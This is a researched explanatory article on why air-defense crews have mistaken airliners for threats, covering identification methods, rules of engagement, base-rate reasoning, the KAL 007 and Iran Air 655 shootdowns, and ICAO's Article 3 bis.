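# Why Air Defenses Keep Mistaking Airliners for Threats

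## How air defenses decide what an aircraft is

A military's air defense consists of the radars, missiles, guns, fighter aircraft and command posts that protect its territory, troops or ships from air attack. Most of what its radars pick up is harmless. Airliners, cargo planes and the military's own jets share the sky with possible attackers, and at a distance all of them first appear as radar echoes. Several times since the 1980s, a crew has mistaken an airliner for an attacker and fired. The American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf in 1988. A Buk surface-to-air missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014. Iranian missiles brought down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020, and in December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines jet crashed in Kazakhstan after Russian air-defense fire damaged it.

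Each of these was an identification failure, meaning that somebody treated an aircraft as a threat when it was not one. The term covers faults in the sensor, the classification, the coordination between units and the decision to fire, because these are hard to separate in practice. *Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, examined fratricide, the mistaken shooting down of one's own or an ally's aircraft, and its equivalent on the ground. It noted that investigators of particular incidents usually found the fatal shot to be the last in a series of mistakes. A US Army tally in the study attributed 45% of 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam to poor coordination, and only 26% to misidentified targets.

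The cases considered here are those in which an organized air defense, meaning a crew with a weapon and superiors to answer to, fired on an airliner by mistake. Attacks by people who knew they were shooting at a harmless airliner pose a different problem, as do insurgents' shoulder-fired missiles, where there is usually no radar picture to misread and no command procedure to reform. Military aircraft shot down by their own side are included only as evidence of how identification works. A long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment contributed to the US Navy shooting down its own F/A-18 fighter, according to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025), which reports on the Navy's investigation. On December 4, 2026, an American F-16 went down in the Middle East and its pilot ejected after "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to The Daily News' *'Incorrect targeting'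 cited in US jet crash* (2026).

### From echo to launch

The U.S. Army (2020) divides an engagement into six steps in its manual on air and missile defense operations. Operators first watch the airspace, then detect an object of possible military interest, and then track and identify it. A track is a radar system's record of one moving object, with its number, position, speed and height. A computer builds the track by joining each new echo to the earlier ones. Identifying the object involves classifying it (as an airplane or a cruise missile, and if possible by type and owner), telling real objects from decoys, and judging whether it is friendly or hostile. In the fourth step, threat evaluation, the crew or the computer works out where the object is heading and when it will arrive, and pairs it with a weapon. The crew fires in the fifth step and assesses whether to fire again in the sixth.

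The later steps do little to catch a mistake in the earlier ones. If an airliner's normal route passes over a warship and someone has labeled its track hostile, threat evaluation will treat the airliner as an attacker and accurately estimate when it will reach the ship.

Who may do what along the way depends on the rules of engagement, a military's orders on when its forces may use weapons. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the American doctrine for all the armed services, there are three separate permissions. Identification authority is the right to put a label on a track. Commit authority is the right to prepare, for instance by sending a fighter toward the track or telling a missile battery to follow it. Engagement authority is the power to order fire. A unit that may prepare may not therefore shoot, and where one unit holds both powers the decision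 to shoot is still a separate one. (The American military reissued this doctrine in 2023. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* notes a single change of wording in the definition of combat identification, "achieving" for "attaining".)

Militaries face a dilemma over how far down the hierarchy to place the authority to fire. The U.S. Army wants it at the lowest level possible, since a crew that has to ask permission may run out of time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also allow a senior commander to keep it, so that a junior unit does not escalate a conflict by accident. Consultation brings in people who may know something the crew does not, such as which airliner has just taken off. But it takes minutes, and only about seven passed between the takeoff of Iran Air 655 and the missile launch. American unit commanders also always keep the right of self-defense,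 so a crew that mistakes an airliner for an attacker can fire without asking anyone.

Another setting determines what crews must establish before they fire. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defense or on a direct order. With the same radar picture, crews may therefore fire at an unidentified airliner under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight".

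### What each clue can prove

Airliners carry a transponder, a device that answers radar queries with a code and, usually, the aircraft's height. An air traffic control radar sends its query on 1,030 megahertz, the transponder replies on 1,090, and the controller's display attaches the code and height to the track. Military transponders use the same two frequencies, which the Office of Technology Assessment traced to an American design begun in 1942. Military aircraft can also send civil codes, and often do in shared airspace, so a civil code is good evidence of an airliner but not proof. A missing code is even weaker evidence that the aircraft is not an airliner, since the transponder may have failed or the air defense battery may lack equipment for civil queries. An operator can also match a reply to the wrong track when two aircraft are close together or when the query goes out in the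 wrong direction.

With ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast), an aircraft gets its position from satellite navigation and broadcasts it, along with its identity, without waiting for a query. Anyone with a receiver can pick up the broadcasts, which is how the public can follow flights on websites. The broadcasts are neither encrypted nor authenticated, so an attacker with a transmitter could imitate an airliner. Jamming satellite navigation can also erase or corrupt the broadcast position. ADS-B helps an air defense crew only if the crew has a receiver and can overlay the broadcast position on its own radar tracks.

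IFF, or identification friend or foe, is the military counterpart of the transponder. A radar sends an encrypted query, and a friendly aircraft loaded with the current key sends back a valid reply. A valid reply confirms a friend, but silence doesn't prove that an aircraft is an enemy, because it could also be a neutral or a friend with a broken set or an outdated key. Airliners can never send a valid reply because they aren't given the keys. The older American standard, Mode 4, changed its code once a day, while its successor, Mode 5, does so every few seconds, Asia Times reported. The Pentagon office in charge set June 2020 as the date for converting all systems. Better IFF helps airliners only indirectly, by reducing the number of other aircraft that remain unidentified.

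The system is unreliable even between friendly forces. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the 2003 Iraq war, as it had in many earlier training exercises. Some American air defense units in Europe also told researchers in the early 1990s that handling the secret keys was so burdensome that it stifled their IFF training.

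When crews lack physical evidence of what an aircraft is, they judge it by whether it follows the rules. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this procedural identification. An aircraft that keeps to its assigned route, height and time counts as friendly, and one that strays may count as hostile if no other evidence identifies it. For airliners, the rules are published airways and filed flight plans. Under the Joint Chiefs' doctrine, civil aircraft, even an adversary's, may use an international air corridor until the responsible authority closes it and issues a notice. This method can fail because airliners leave late, detour around storms and take shortcuts with a controller's permission, and because an attacker can fly along an airway.

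Speed and climb are convenient clues because every radar measures movement. They distinguish an airliner quite well from a light aircraft or a ballistic missile, but poorly from a fighter. Airliners cruise at roughly 450 to 500 knots, which is also a normal speed for a fighter not using its afterburner. A climb suggests a departing airliner and a dive suggests an attack, but this helps only if the operator reads the change in altitude correctly.

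Radar and radio emissions reveal more about equipment. Each model of radar transmits with characteristic frequencies and pulses, so detecting a fighter's targeting radar is strong evidence that the aircraft is a fighter. An attacker can keep its radar off, however. The Office of Technology Assessment also described a technique that identifies a jet engine by its spinning fan blades, which slightly shift the frequency of a radar echo in a way specific to each type of engine. It should at least distinguish a fighter from a transport, whose fans are larger and slower. But it needs a good view into the engine intakes, and it can't distinguish between aircraft with the same engine, which the civil Boeing 757 and the military C-17 transport can have.

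Crews can also call the aircraft by radio. An unanswered call proves little, because the pilots may be listening to a different frequency, or may hear a warning to an "unidentified aircraft" at some position and speed and not realize it is meant for them. A reply is not much better evidence unless someone can confirm it. American doctrine accepts a radar contact as positively identified when it matches an authenticated report from an air traffic control agency, so a working line to civil controllers can identify an aircraft when more time on radar would not.

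Identifying aircraft by sight, the oldest method, is less reliable than it sounds. The Russian Su-27 fighter resembles the American F-14 from head-on and the F-16 from some other angles, according to a trade-journal account cited by the Office of Technology Assessment. Missiles also reach well beyond the distance at which anyone can make out an aircraft's shape. In air defense training, crews with the shortest-range weapons made the most identification errors because the jet was nearly on top of them by the time they had to decide. A gun crew that had just come under simulated attack was also much more likely to judge the next airplane hostile, whatever it was.

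### How crews put the clues together

No single clue is enough to identify an aircraft, so the result depends on how people combine them. *Air Threat Assessment*, by Liebhaber and Feher, summarizes interviews and experiments with US Navy personnel who had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air defense roles. It lists 18 clues, of which a participant typically used between 6 and 13. The six that mattered most were where the aircraft came from, its IFF response, intelligence reports, height, distance from an airway, and radar emissions.

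Participants first formed a hypothesis (this is an airliner, this is a fighter) and then checked the clues that belonged to it. When a clue conflicted, the researchers found no sign that anyone switched to a different hypothesis. Participants fitted the clue into the hypothesis they had, and in about 36% of such cases they supplied a reason for it, such as a presumed intention of the pilot. One surprising value among the six main clues could still change how threatening a track seemed, even when the overall pattern pointed the other way. Near a coast, a speed of 250 knots added 0.2 to a threat rating that ran from 1 to 7, and 500 knots added 1.8. An airliner at cruising speed would have received nearly the full 1.8-point increase.

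These studies covered one navy, and Liebhaber and Feher inferred the mental templates from people's behavior without investigating how the templates formed. Still, the finding suggests that extra data arriving late in an encounter may help less than one would hope, because a crew whose first guess is "fighter" will be looking at clues that matter for fighters.

### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic fire

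How much of this work the computer does depends on the operating mode. In manual operation, the computer maintains the tracks, and the crew selects the target and fires. In semi-automatic operation, the computer ranks threats, pairs them with weapons and recommends launches, and a person approves each launch. In automatic operation, the computer launches when a track meets the criteria in its software, unless a person intervenes in time.

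The crew of a Patriot, an American ground-based missile system, can automate identification and launch separately. The computer can label tracks automatically while people control the launch, or the reverse. So "a human made the decision" may mean only that a person fired at a track that software had labeled as a missile, without helping to identify it.

According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, automatic identification reduces workload and saves time when the sky is crowded, but it can also lead to fratricide, fire on civilians, or protection for an enemy misidentified as a friend. The case for automation is that massed missile attacks leave people too little time to examine each track. The Defense Science Board said Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic for that reason. Automation also creates a risk of automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output without checking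 it enough.

### Why a good warning can usually be wrong

Suppose a system flags 99% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones. Even with that accuracy, the chance that a flagged track is hostile depends on the base rate, meaning how common real threats are among all the aircraft a crew sees. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic and don't describe any real system.

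| Per 100,000 tracks (invented figures) | One track in 1,000 hostile | One track in 50 hostile |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hostile tracks | 100 | 2,000 |
| Hostile tracks flagged | 99 | 1,980 |
| Harmless tracks | 99,900 | 98,000 |
| Harmless tracks flagged | 999 | 980 |
| Share of flagged tracks that are hostile | 9% | 67% |

In the first column, false alarms outnumber real ones ten to one because there are so many more harmless aircraft to misidentify. The second column differs only in its traffic, with the same equipment and error rates.

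The effect of a second check is easier to see in odds. When a check flags a track, the odds that the track is hostile are multiplied by 99, the ratio of the rate at which the check flags hostile tracks (99%) to the rate at which it flags harmless ones (1%). With one hostile track for every 999 harmless ones, the odds rise from 1:999 to 99:999, or a probability of about 9%. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also flags the track, the odds rise to 9,801:999, or about 91%.

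The probability improves that much only if the second report is independent of the first. If a second ship reports the track as hostile because it received that label from the first ship over a data link, it would have sent the same report whether or not the label was true. The ratio for such a report is 1, and the probability stays at 9%. An independent report and a repeated one can look the same to the officer in charge, who in either case sees two sources calling the track hostile. Many real checks are only partly independent. For example, a single error in the aircraft's position could produce both "off the airway" and "no flight plan found".

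A crew can also be wrong about the base rate. Crew members who have just heard that an attack is imminent may assume that one track in 50 is hostile when the true figure is still one in 1,000. They will then believe a flag is right two times in three when it is right one time in eleven. Telling crews to ignore warnings would be a poor remedy, because sometimes the warning is sound and the higher figure is correct.

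Real ratios can be more lopsided than the invented one. In the 2003 Iraq war, the Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. With about 60 Patriot fire units in the field, there were millions of occasions on which a unit might observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen somewhere. The ratio is a rough guide because flights and tracks are different units, but at 4,000 to 1, about 2% of the invented system's flags would be correct.

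### Firing wrongly and failing to fire

Holding fire can also kill, so a 9% chance that a track is hostile is not by itself enough reason to hold fire. In simple terms, shooting does less expected harm than holding fire when the chance that the track is hostile, times the harm of letting an attacker through, exceeds the chance that it is harmless, times the harm of destroying it. At 9%, the missed attack would have to be about ten times as bad as the mistaken shot, while at 67% it would have to be only half as bad. A crew guarding a city against a possible nuclear weapon and a crew guarding an empty airfield could therefore reasonably act differently on the same radar picture.

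Militaries openly weigh the risk of shooting down friendly aircraft against the risk of letting enemy ones through. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a raid by many aircraft and cruise missiles, some perhaps carrying weapons of mass destruction, in which a commander may have to accept weaker identification and more fratricide to keep even one from getting through. The Office of Technology Assessment drew a curve showing that as safeguards tighten, losses to friendly fire fall and losses to enemy fire rise, with total losses lowest somewhere in the middle. The office also noted that defenders of an aircraft carrier treat an ambiguous aircraft as potentially hostile until it is proven friendly, while a fighter pilot covering a wide area wants positive evidence of an enemy before firing.

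The US Navy made both errors in the same waters within about fourteen months. In 1987 the frigate Stark failed to recognize an attacking Iraqi aircraft as a threat, and in 1988 the Vincennes fired on an airliner. Liebhaber and Feher cite the two incidents as the reason the Navy began researching how crews decide. A reform that only made crews slower to shoot would have helped in the case of the Vincennes but perhaps not the Stark. Better evidence, such as a second independent check, is the only kind of change that reduces both errors.

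The fratricide curve adds up a force's own deaths from friendly and enemy fire. It leaves out passengers on foreign airliners, so a military could find the point on the curve that minimizes its own losses and still put those passengers at a risk it never counted.

### When a lesson has traveled

After a shootdown, inquiries usually recommend changes such as a new display, a direct line to civil controllers, or a tighter rule on who may order fire. Lesson transfer, the passing of a lesson to another organization, has occurred if another military knew of the lesson, adopted it, and still followed it in the next emergency.

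The tests call for different evidence. The first is met if officers in the second organization read the inquiry or heard a briefing on it. News coverage alone is weak evidence, since officers may know that an airliner was shot down without knowing which operator misread which number. Evidence of adoption appears in orders, equipment, training and budgets. The last test, what a crew does when it expects an attack and has only minutes to decide, is the hardest to apply because such moments are rare. Years without a shootdown may mean that a reform works, or only that no crew has yet had to rely on it with an unidentified aircraft approaching.

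## Fighter interceptions and the 1984 treaty rule

In 1973, 1978 and 1983, fighter pilots caught up with airliners that had strayed off course and fired on them. Unlike most air defense crews, who never see the aircraft they are judging, these pilots could fly up and look, which might be expected to prevent most mistakes. These cases are a baseline for later ones, in which the people who fired had little more than radar to go by.

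### Libyan Arab Airlines 114 and KAL 902

On February 21, 1973, a Libyan Arab Airlines Boeing 727 bound for Cairo strayed over the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel then occupied, probably because of a navigation error. *ICAO and the Use of Force Against Civil Aerial Intruders* (Augustin, 1998) reconstructs the incident using records of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets rules for civil flying. Israeli fighters intercepted the plane in daylight. By Israel's account, they recognized it as Libyan and spent seven minutes signaling it to follow them and land. When it did not, they fired tracers across its path, then at a wing tip, then near the root of a wing, hoping to force it down. It crashed while trying to land, and 108 of the 113 people aboard died.

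The fighter pilots identified the aircraft correctly but misjudged what it was doing. Israel said it had intelligence of a plan to crash a hijacked plane onto Tel Aviv, so the airline markings did not reassure them, and the crew's failure to follow looked like hostile intent. Survivors' testimony suggested that the crew had not seen or understood the signals. Israel's chief of staff said afterward that his forces would not have fired had they known it was a civilian plane carrying passengers.

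Korean Air Lines Flight 902, a Boeing 707 flying from Paris to Seoul via Anchorage, entered Soviet airspace near Murmansk on April 20, 1978. A Soviet fighter fired on it and damaged its left wing, but its pilots managed to land, and 107 of the 109 people aboard survived. Five years before the next case, the Soviet military had already encountered an intruder that turned out to be a lost Korean airliner.

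### How KAL 007 became a spy plane

Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a Boeing 747 with 269 people aboard, left Anchorage for Seoul at 13:00 Universal Time on August 31, 1983. According to the *Summary of Findings and Conclusions* in ICAO's 1993 report on the disaster, the plane soon began to drift north of its route and kept drifting for over five hours without the crew noticing.

The autopilot could either hold a compass heading or follow the planned route using the inertial navigation system, which calculates position from the aircraft's own movements. The system would take over only if the plane was within 7.5 nautical miles of the route. ICAO concluded that the crew had either left the autopilot in heading mode or switched it to inertial navigation when the plane was too far from the route, and had failed to notice. The 747 held a magnetic heading of about 245 degrees until the missiles struck,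 when it was about 500 kilometers off course. ICAO found that such slips were not uncommon. Most newer cockpits display the heading mode more clearly.

At about 16:00 the airliner passed south of an American RC-135, a four-engined reconnaissance aircraft circling northeast of the Kamchatka Peninsula. Soviet operators plotted the airliner as track 6065 and marked it "81", meaning one unidentified aircraft. ICAO found that the air defense command assumed it was an RC-135 because its behavior, together with the RC-135's radio transmissions, resembled earlier American intrusions. Fighters took off from Kamchatka but failed to intercept it. At 17:27 the commanding general on Sakhalin, the next Soviet territory along its path, heard that an RC-135 was on its way, although the identification was still provisional. When Sakhalin's radars picked the aircraft up at 17:45, operators marked it "91",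 meaning one military aircraft, before any pilot had seen it.

Gennadi Osipovich, the pilot of a Su-15 fighter, reported at 18:08 that he could see the target 4.5 to 5 kilometers away but could not tell its type in the dark. Somebody suggested that four contrails would mean the plane was an RC-135, but a 747 also has four engines. Osipovich then queried the aircraft with the Soviet IFF system and got no response, but no foreign airliner would have responded. ICAO also learned that Japanese military radar was receiving a transponder code from the plane. Japan's representatives said their operators had not known that the plane was an airliner off its route.

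At 18:17 an air defense officer mentioned that the aircraft might be carrying passengers. The recordings obtained by ICAO include a remark that without lights "it cannot be a passenger" aircraft. A minute later Osipovich reported that the aircraft's navigation lights and flashing beacon were on, so the command no longer had that reason to rule out an airliner. Ground control then told him to flash his lights, force the intruder to land and fire a warning burst, and he reported doing so.

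Nobody in the airliner's cockpit noticed the cannon fire. In interviews published in 1991 and summarized by ICAO, Osipovich said that he had fired more than 200 armor-piercing rounds but had no tracers, which a pilot could have seen at night. But Russia's defense ministry told ICAO that every fourth or fifth round in fighters' cannons was routinely a tracer. Osipovich had not tried the radio because he would have had to change frequency and lose contact with his controllers. He also said that Soviet pilots did not study foreign airliners, so he might not have recognized the plane even if he had looked more closely.

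Shortly after 18:20 the airliner, whose crew was in routine contact with Tokyo, climbed from 33,000 to 35,000 feet. The fighter overshot it, and commanders took the climb for an evasive maneuver. They were also running out of time, because the aircraft was about to fly past Sakhalin. At 18:22 they again ordered it destroyed, and at 18:26 at least one of Osipovich's two missiles hit. ICAO found that time had become the most important consideration and that some doubt about the aircraft's identity apparently remained.

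The commanders on Sakhalin had to decide before the intruder left, whereas a crew facing an incoming bomber has to decide before it can do harm. If the commanders had let a real RC-135 go, they would have lost some secrets and some face, which is far less serious than missing a bomber, so they had much less reason to fire while in doubt.

### Whether the Soviets knew

The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of knowingly shooting down an airliner. But American intercepts soon showed that the Soviets had believed it was a spy plane, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007*. The CIA (1986) later told Senator Jesse Helms that Soviet personnel "consciously chose to fire at the aircraft", which is consistent with both accounts.

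The Christian Science Monitor's *Revisiting Korean Airlines Flight 007*, an opinion piece from 1996, rejected the mistaken-identity explanation. It argued that the RC-135 never came within 80 miles of the airliner and was back on the ground in Alaska when the missiles were fired, that Soviet operators had given the two aircraft different track numbers, and that a jumbo jet has a different profile from an RC-135. These points are good evidence that the mistake was avoidable but weaker evidence that there was no mistake, since an officer who already knew the target was an airliner would probably not have raised that as a possibility. According to MiGFlug, an aviation company's blog, Osipovich came within 200 meters and saw a double row of lit windows, but the command-center transcripts suggest that he never came closer than about 4.5 kilometers.

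### What the flight recorders changed

ICAO's first investigators had neither the flight recorders nor the recordings of Soviet ground control, and the Soviet Union refused to let them visit. Soviet divers had recovered the recorders within two months of the crash. Russia handed over the tapes in January 1993, and ICAO completed its investigation that year.

| Question | 1983 report | 1993 report |
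|---|---|---|
| Why was the plane off course? | A constant heading, or a 10-degree error in the longitude entered at Anchorage | A constant heading |
| Did its crew know about the fighters? | No sign of it | No, and the cockpit recording supports this |
| Did the Soviets call on the distress frequency? | The Soviet Union said it had tried twice; investigators could not check | No |
| What did the Soviets think it was? | An intelligence aircraft | An RC-135, with some doubt remaining |
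| Did they try hard enough to identify it? | No | No, and time pressure was a reason |

So the investigators were right about the main identification failure in 1983. Ten years later they found out how it had happened, including the doubts on the ground and the time pressure, and that account is the part another air force could have learned from.

ICAO's governing Council published the 1993 report without endorsing it. According to the British delegation's telegram home, *Fact Finding Investigation into Shooting Down of Korean Airlines Boeing 747* (UKREP ICAO, 1993), Russia and South Korea accepted the factual sections but contested different parts of the conclusions.

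### Article 3 bis

In 1973, a few months after the Libyan shootdown, ICAO's members voted on a ban on using force against foreign civil aircraft, but it fell short of the required two-thirds majority. After KAL 007 was shot down, they held a special assembly in Montreal in April and May 1984 and agreed to add such a ban, Article 3 bis, to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO.

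The new article in the treaty, formally the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), recognizes that all states must "refrain from resorting to the use of weapons" against civil aircraft in flight. A state that intercepts a civil aircraft must not endanger it or the people aboard. In return, a state may order a trespassing civil aircraft to land, and the aircraft must obey. Governments must make disobedience punishable and prevent the deliberate misuse of aircraft registered with them. These provisions responded to the many delegations that wanted to protect their airspace as well as passengers.

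The article also does not change states' rights and obligations under the UN Charter, including the right of self-defense against armed attack. Britain's delegation told the assembly that self-defense was the only exception to the ban in peacetime. This exception matters if someone uses an airliner as a weapon, as Israel feared in 1973. But the article does not address a state that mistakenly believes it is under attack, and Augustin finds ambiguities in the article's wording. A separate clause, Article 89, preserves states' freedom of action in wartime.

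Ratification took until October 1998, but many governments already regarded the ban as existing law. ICAO's *Protocol relating to an amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation*, the document that states ratified, says its aim is to "reaffirm" a principle. The UN Security Council invoked the article in 1996, before it was in force, after Cuba shot down two small American planes.

### New procedures for interception

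ICAO had been slow to standardize signals for fighters intercepting airliners. In 1957 its technical body, the Air Navigation Commission, advised against standard signals because they might cause confusion and even danger. ICAO recommended a set in 1966, and Israel said its pilots had used signals of this kind in 1973.

In South Korea's published version, KOCA's *ENR 1.12 Interception of Civil Aircraft* (2016), the fighter signals "you have been intercepted, follow me" by rocking its wings and, at night, also flashing its navigation lights at irregular intervals. The airliner rocks its wings in reply and follows. If the airliner is too slow to keep up, the fighter flies a racetrack pattern and rocks its wings each time it passes.

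After KAL 007 was shot down, the Commission judged the existing provisions adequate if everyone applied them. But it suggested turning some recommendations into standards, because governments must notify ICAO when they depart from a standard. France wanted the Commission to consider doing this for the recommendation that interceptors carry a radio for the distress frequency, 121.5 megahertz, which Osipovich had never used. ICAO published an interception manual in 1984, and amendments to four of the treaty's technical annexes took effect in November 1986, according to ICAO.

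### What the rule does for a mistaken crew

Article 3 bis fits the Libyan case fairly well. The Israeli pilots knew they were beside an airliner and fired to make it land. The article forbids that unless the state can justify it as self-defense, so a pilot or commander who knew the rule would have had a reason to stop.

KAL 007 is a harder case. The Soviet government said in September 1983 that its pilots could not have known the aircraft was civil. Ten years later, Russia's representative told the ICAO Council that there had been "no doubts" that it was a military intruder, and that Soviet forces had therefore followed their rules for intercepting military aircraft instead of the international rules for civil ones. ICAO's investigators disagreed that there had been no doubts. But the statement shows a gap in the scheme, which can protect an airliner only if a military crew recognizes that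 it may be civil. A crew that fully accepts Article 3 bis may still fire if it believes the aircraft is a fighter or a spy plane.

ICAO cannot close this gap by writing better procedures for the military. The Chicago Convention applies to civil aircraft and exempts "state aircraft", which are those used in military, customs and police services. Governments promise only that their regulations for state aircraft will have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft". As worded, this promise does not cover procedures for a missile battery, because a battery is not an aircraft. Article 3 bis does apply to missiles, but it contains only a prohibition, with no instructions for identifying a target. ICAO also depends on its members' cooperation. When it asked governments in 1983 whether they followed the provisions relevant to KAL 007, only 47 had replied by mid-December. Tseng (2023),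 in *ICAO and Global Governance*, attributes ICAO's weakness in shootdown cases partly to such outside influences and partly to its own legal limits.

The article protects all civil aircraft, whether or not anyone has recognized them, so a state that fires at an unidentified aircraft takes the risk that it is civil, and can reduce that risk only by identifying the aircraft first. The ICAO Council had already taken a similar view in March 1984, when it called the destruction of KAL 007 a violation of international law, although its investigators had reported that the Soviets mistook the plane for an intelligence aircraft. On this reading, an honest mistake is not a sufficient excuse, which gives governments a reason to train and equip their crews to identify aircraft before firing.

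The article does not specify how much checking is enough. Interception procedures partly answer this for fighter pilots, who must call on the distress frequency, move to where the other crew can see them, signal, and wait for a response. Osipovich's commanders could have ordered all of those steps. Crews on ships or at missile batteries can make the radio call, but they cannot fly alongside the aircraft, and the interception manual was not written for them.

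## The shootdown of Iran Air 655 in 1988

By 1987 Iran and Iraq had been at war for almost seven years, and both were attacking oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. The American frigate USS Stark was on escort patrol there on the evening of May 17 when its crew learned of an Iraqi F-1 fighter from an American radar plane, according to Dotterway's (1992) Naval Postgraduate School master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*. Iraq was not fighting the United States, and the crew did not fire on the fighter. The Iraqi pilot fired on the ship, apparently in error, and killed 37 American sailors.

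The Navy then revised its rules of engagement for the Gulf. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that under the new rules commanders "do not have to be shot at before responding". In September 1987 the United States also reissued a notice to airlines, asking aircraft over the Gulf to monitor the distress frequencies and warning that American ships might fire on any that failed to answer or behaved threateningly. Few airlines changed their routes.

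Crowe described these changes in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). It is usually called the Fogarty report, after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. The report also includes an endorsement by General George Crist, the head of US Central Command.

By the summer of 1988, American crews in the Gulf had several reasons to expect an air attack. During a one-day battle on April 18, Iranian F-4 fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by airliners and military aircraft. In June Iran moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence officers warned of a possible attack over the July 4 weekend. Of the 150 aircraft that American ships challenged by radio between June 2 and July 2, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. Yet at least 1,775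 commercial flights passed through the region's Omani control center in a single week that July. Crews rarely had to challenge an airliner, so the aircraft they had challenged were a poor guide to what was flying overhead.

### Seven minutes

The Vincennes had Aegis, a system that combines a long-range radar with computers that track many objects at once and display them to the crew. The ship had been in the Gulf since late May and had never been in combat. On the morning of July 3, it went north to support USS Montgomery, which was watching Iranian gunboats. At 9:45 local time, the Vincennes's helicopter reported fire from the boats, and at 10:13, with permission from superiors, the ship began shooting at them. One of its two main guns jammed at 10:20. To keep the other pointed at the boats, the ship made a hard turn at 30 knots, which threw books and loose equipment onto the floor of the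 combat information center, the room where the crew tracked targets.

Iran Air 655, an Airbus A300, had left Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 10:17 with 290 people aboard, 65 of them children. It was climbing toward 14,000 feet. Aegis recorded the radar and transponder data on tape, so investigators could compare the recording with what the ship's crew remembered. Nobody recorded the ship's internal voice circuits, so the right-hand column below is based mostly on testimony.

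| Local time | Recorded data | What crew members reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | First detected 47 nautical miles away, sending civil code 6760 | Several heard talk of an F-4 or F-14 |
| 10:20 | 6,160 feet at 34 miles, 334 knots, civil code only | A military code, announced as a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles, 350 knots | One officer called out that it might be an airliner |
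| 10:22 | 10,000 feet at 20 miles, 360 knots | Two operators recalled the altitude falling |
| 10:23 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles, 371 knots | The captain's air-defense adviser heard repeated reports of a descent |
| 10:24 | 12,950 feet at 10 miles, 385 knots, as the first missile left | Altitudes from 6,000 to 10,000 feet, and a speed of 445 knots |

When the track appeared, the sailor in charge of identification checked the airline timetable at his console. Flight 655 was due out at 9:50, so it was 27 minutes late, and Crowe later cited this as a reason for the crew's doubts. But Iran's *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (1990), a submission to the International Court of Justice, argues that the crew should have been expecting the flight, because they had the timetable and knew the flight had not yet passed. It also quotes a finding by ICAO's investigators that the flight's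 delays were usually small, which makes the crew's doubts a little easier to understand. Still, the next airliner on the list was not due out until 12:40, so Flight 655 was the one obvious civil explanation for an aircraft on this route at 10:17.

The military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground. The identification supervisor used a separate IFF readout that showed replies only from a chosen band of distance, called the range gate. He selected the airliner's track as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the airliner, but the gate stayed on Bandar Abbas because an operator had to move it by hand. The air that day also bent radar and radio signals along the sea surface, so they traveled farther than usual. A military aircraft parked at the airport could therefore have answered the ship's query, and its reply would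 have appeared on the supervisor's readout as if it came from the airliner.

He saw code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode, and the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code. He announced an F-14, and another crew member labeled the track as an F-14 on the large display in front of the captain. The main Aegis computers, which attach each reply to a particular track, never recorded a Mode II reply from Flight 655. Fogarty's explanation remains an inference, since nobody found the aircraft that sent the reply, but it fits the tapes and the position of the gate.

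The airliner's position also worried Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the Vincennes. It was well inside the 20-mile-wide airway, 3.37 miles west of the center, but Rogers had seen airliners keep close to the centerline and considered three or four miles unusual. The large display in front of his air-defense adviser showed the airway as a line, without its width. When the Pentagon presented its findings, Crowe listed three mistakes, one of which was a report that the plane was outside the airway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

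At 10:21 the Vincennes told the admiral in charge of American forces in the Gulf that an F-14 was approaching and that it meant to fire at 20 miles. The admiral agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no live data link, so his approval lent authority to an identification he could not check. At 20 miles Rogers held fire because his crew had detected no fighter radar. Instead, he had his crew illuminate the aircraft with a targeting radar, which airliners have no equipment to detect. Flight 655 flew on. Rogers gave the order to fire at 10:24:05. The first missile hit the airliner about 40 seconds later, eight miles from the ship.

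### Warnings on the wrong frequencies

The Vincennes called the airliner repeatedly on two frequencies. It addressed an "Iranian fighter" and finally an "Iranian F-14" on 243 megahertz, the military distress frequency. The airliner could not receive that frequency, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Airbus A300B2-203 EP-IBU, Sunday 3 July 1988*. The ship also called on 121.5 megahertz, the civil distress frequency, which the Soviet fighter pilot had not used in 1983. In those calls it addressed an unknown or unidentified aircraft and gave the aircraft's course and speed and, in some calls, its altitude or position.

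Crowe told reporters that the plane had ignored seven warnings. UPI (1988) reported that ICAO's investigators confirmed the ship had sent warnings but counted four on the civil frequency, and thought the pilots might not have been listening to it. Fogarty thought they probably were not, because they were busy with the climb and had to talk to two sets of air traffic controllers. He added that the calls did not make clear which aircraft the ship meant.

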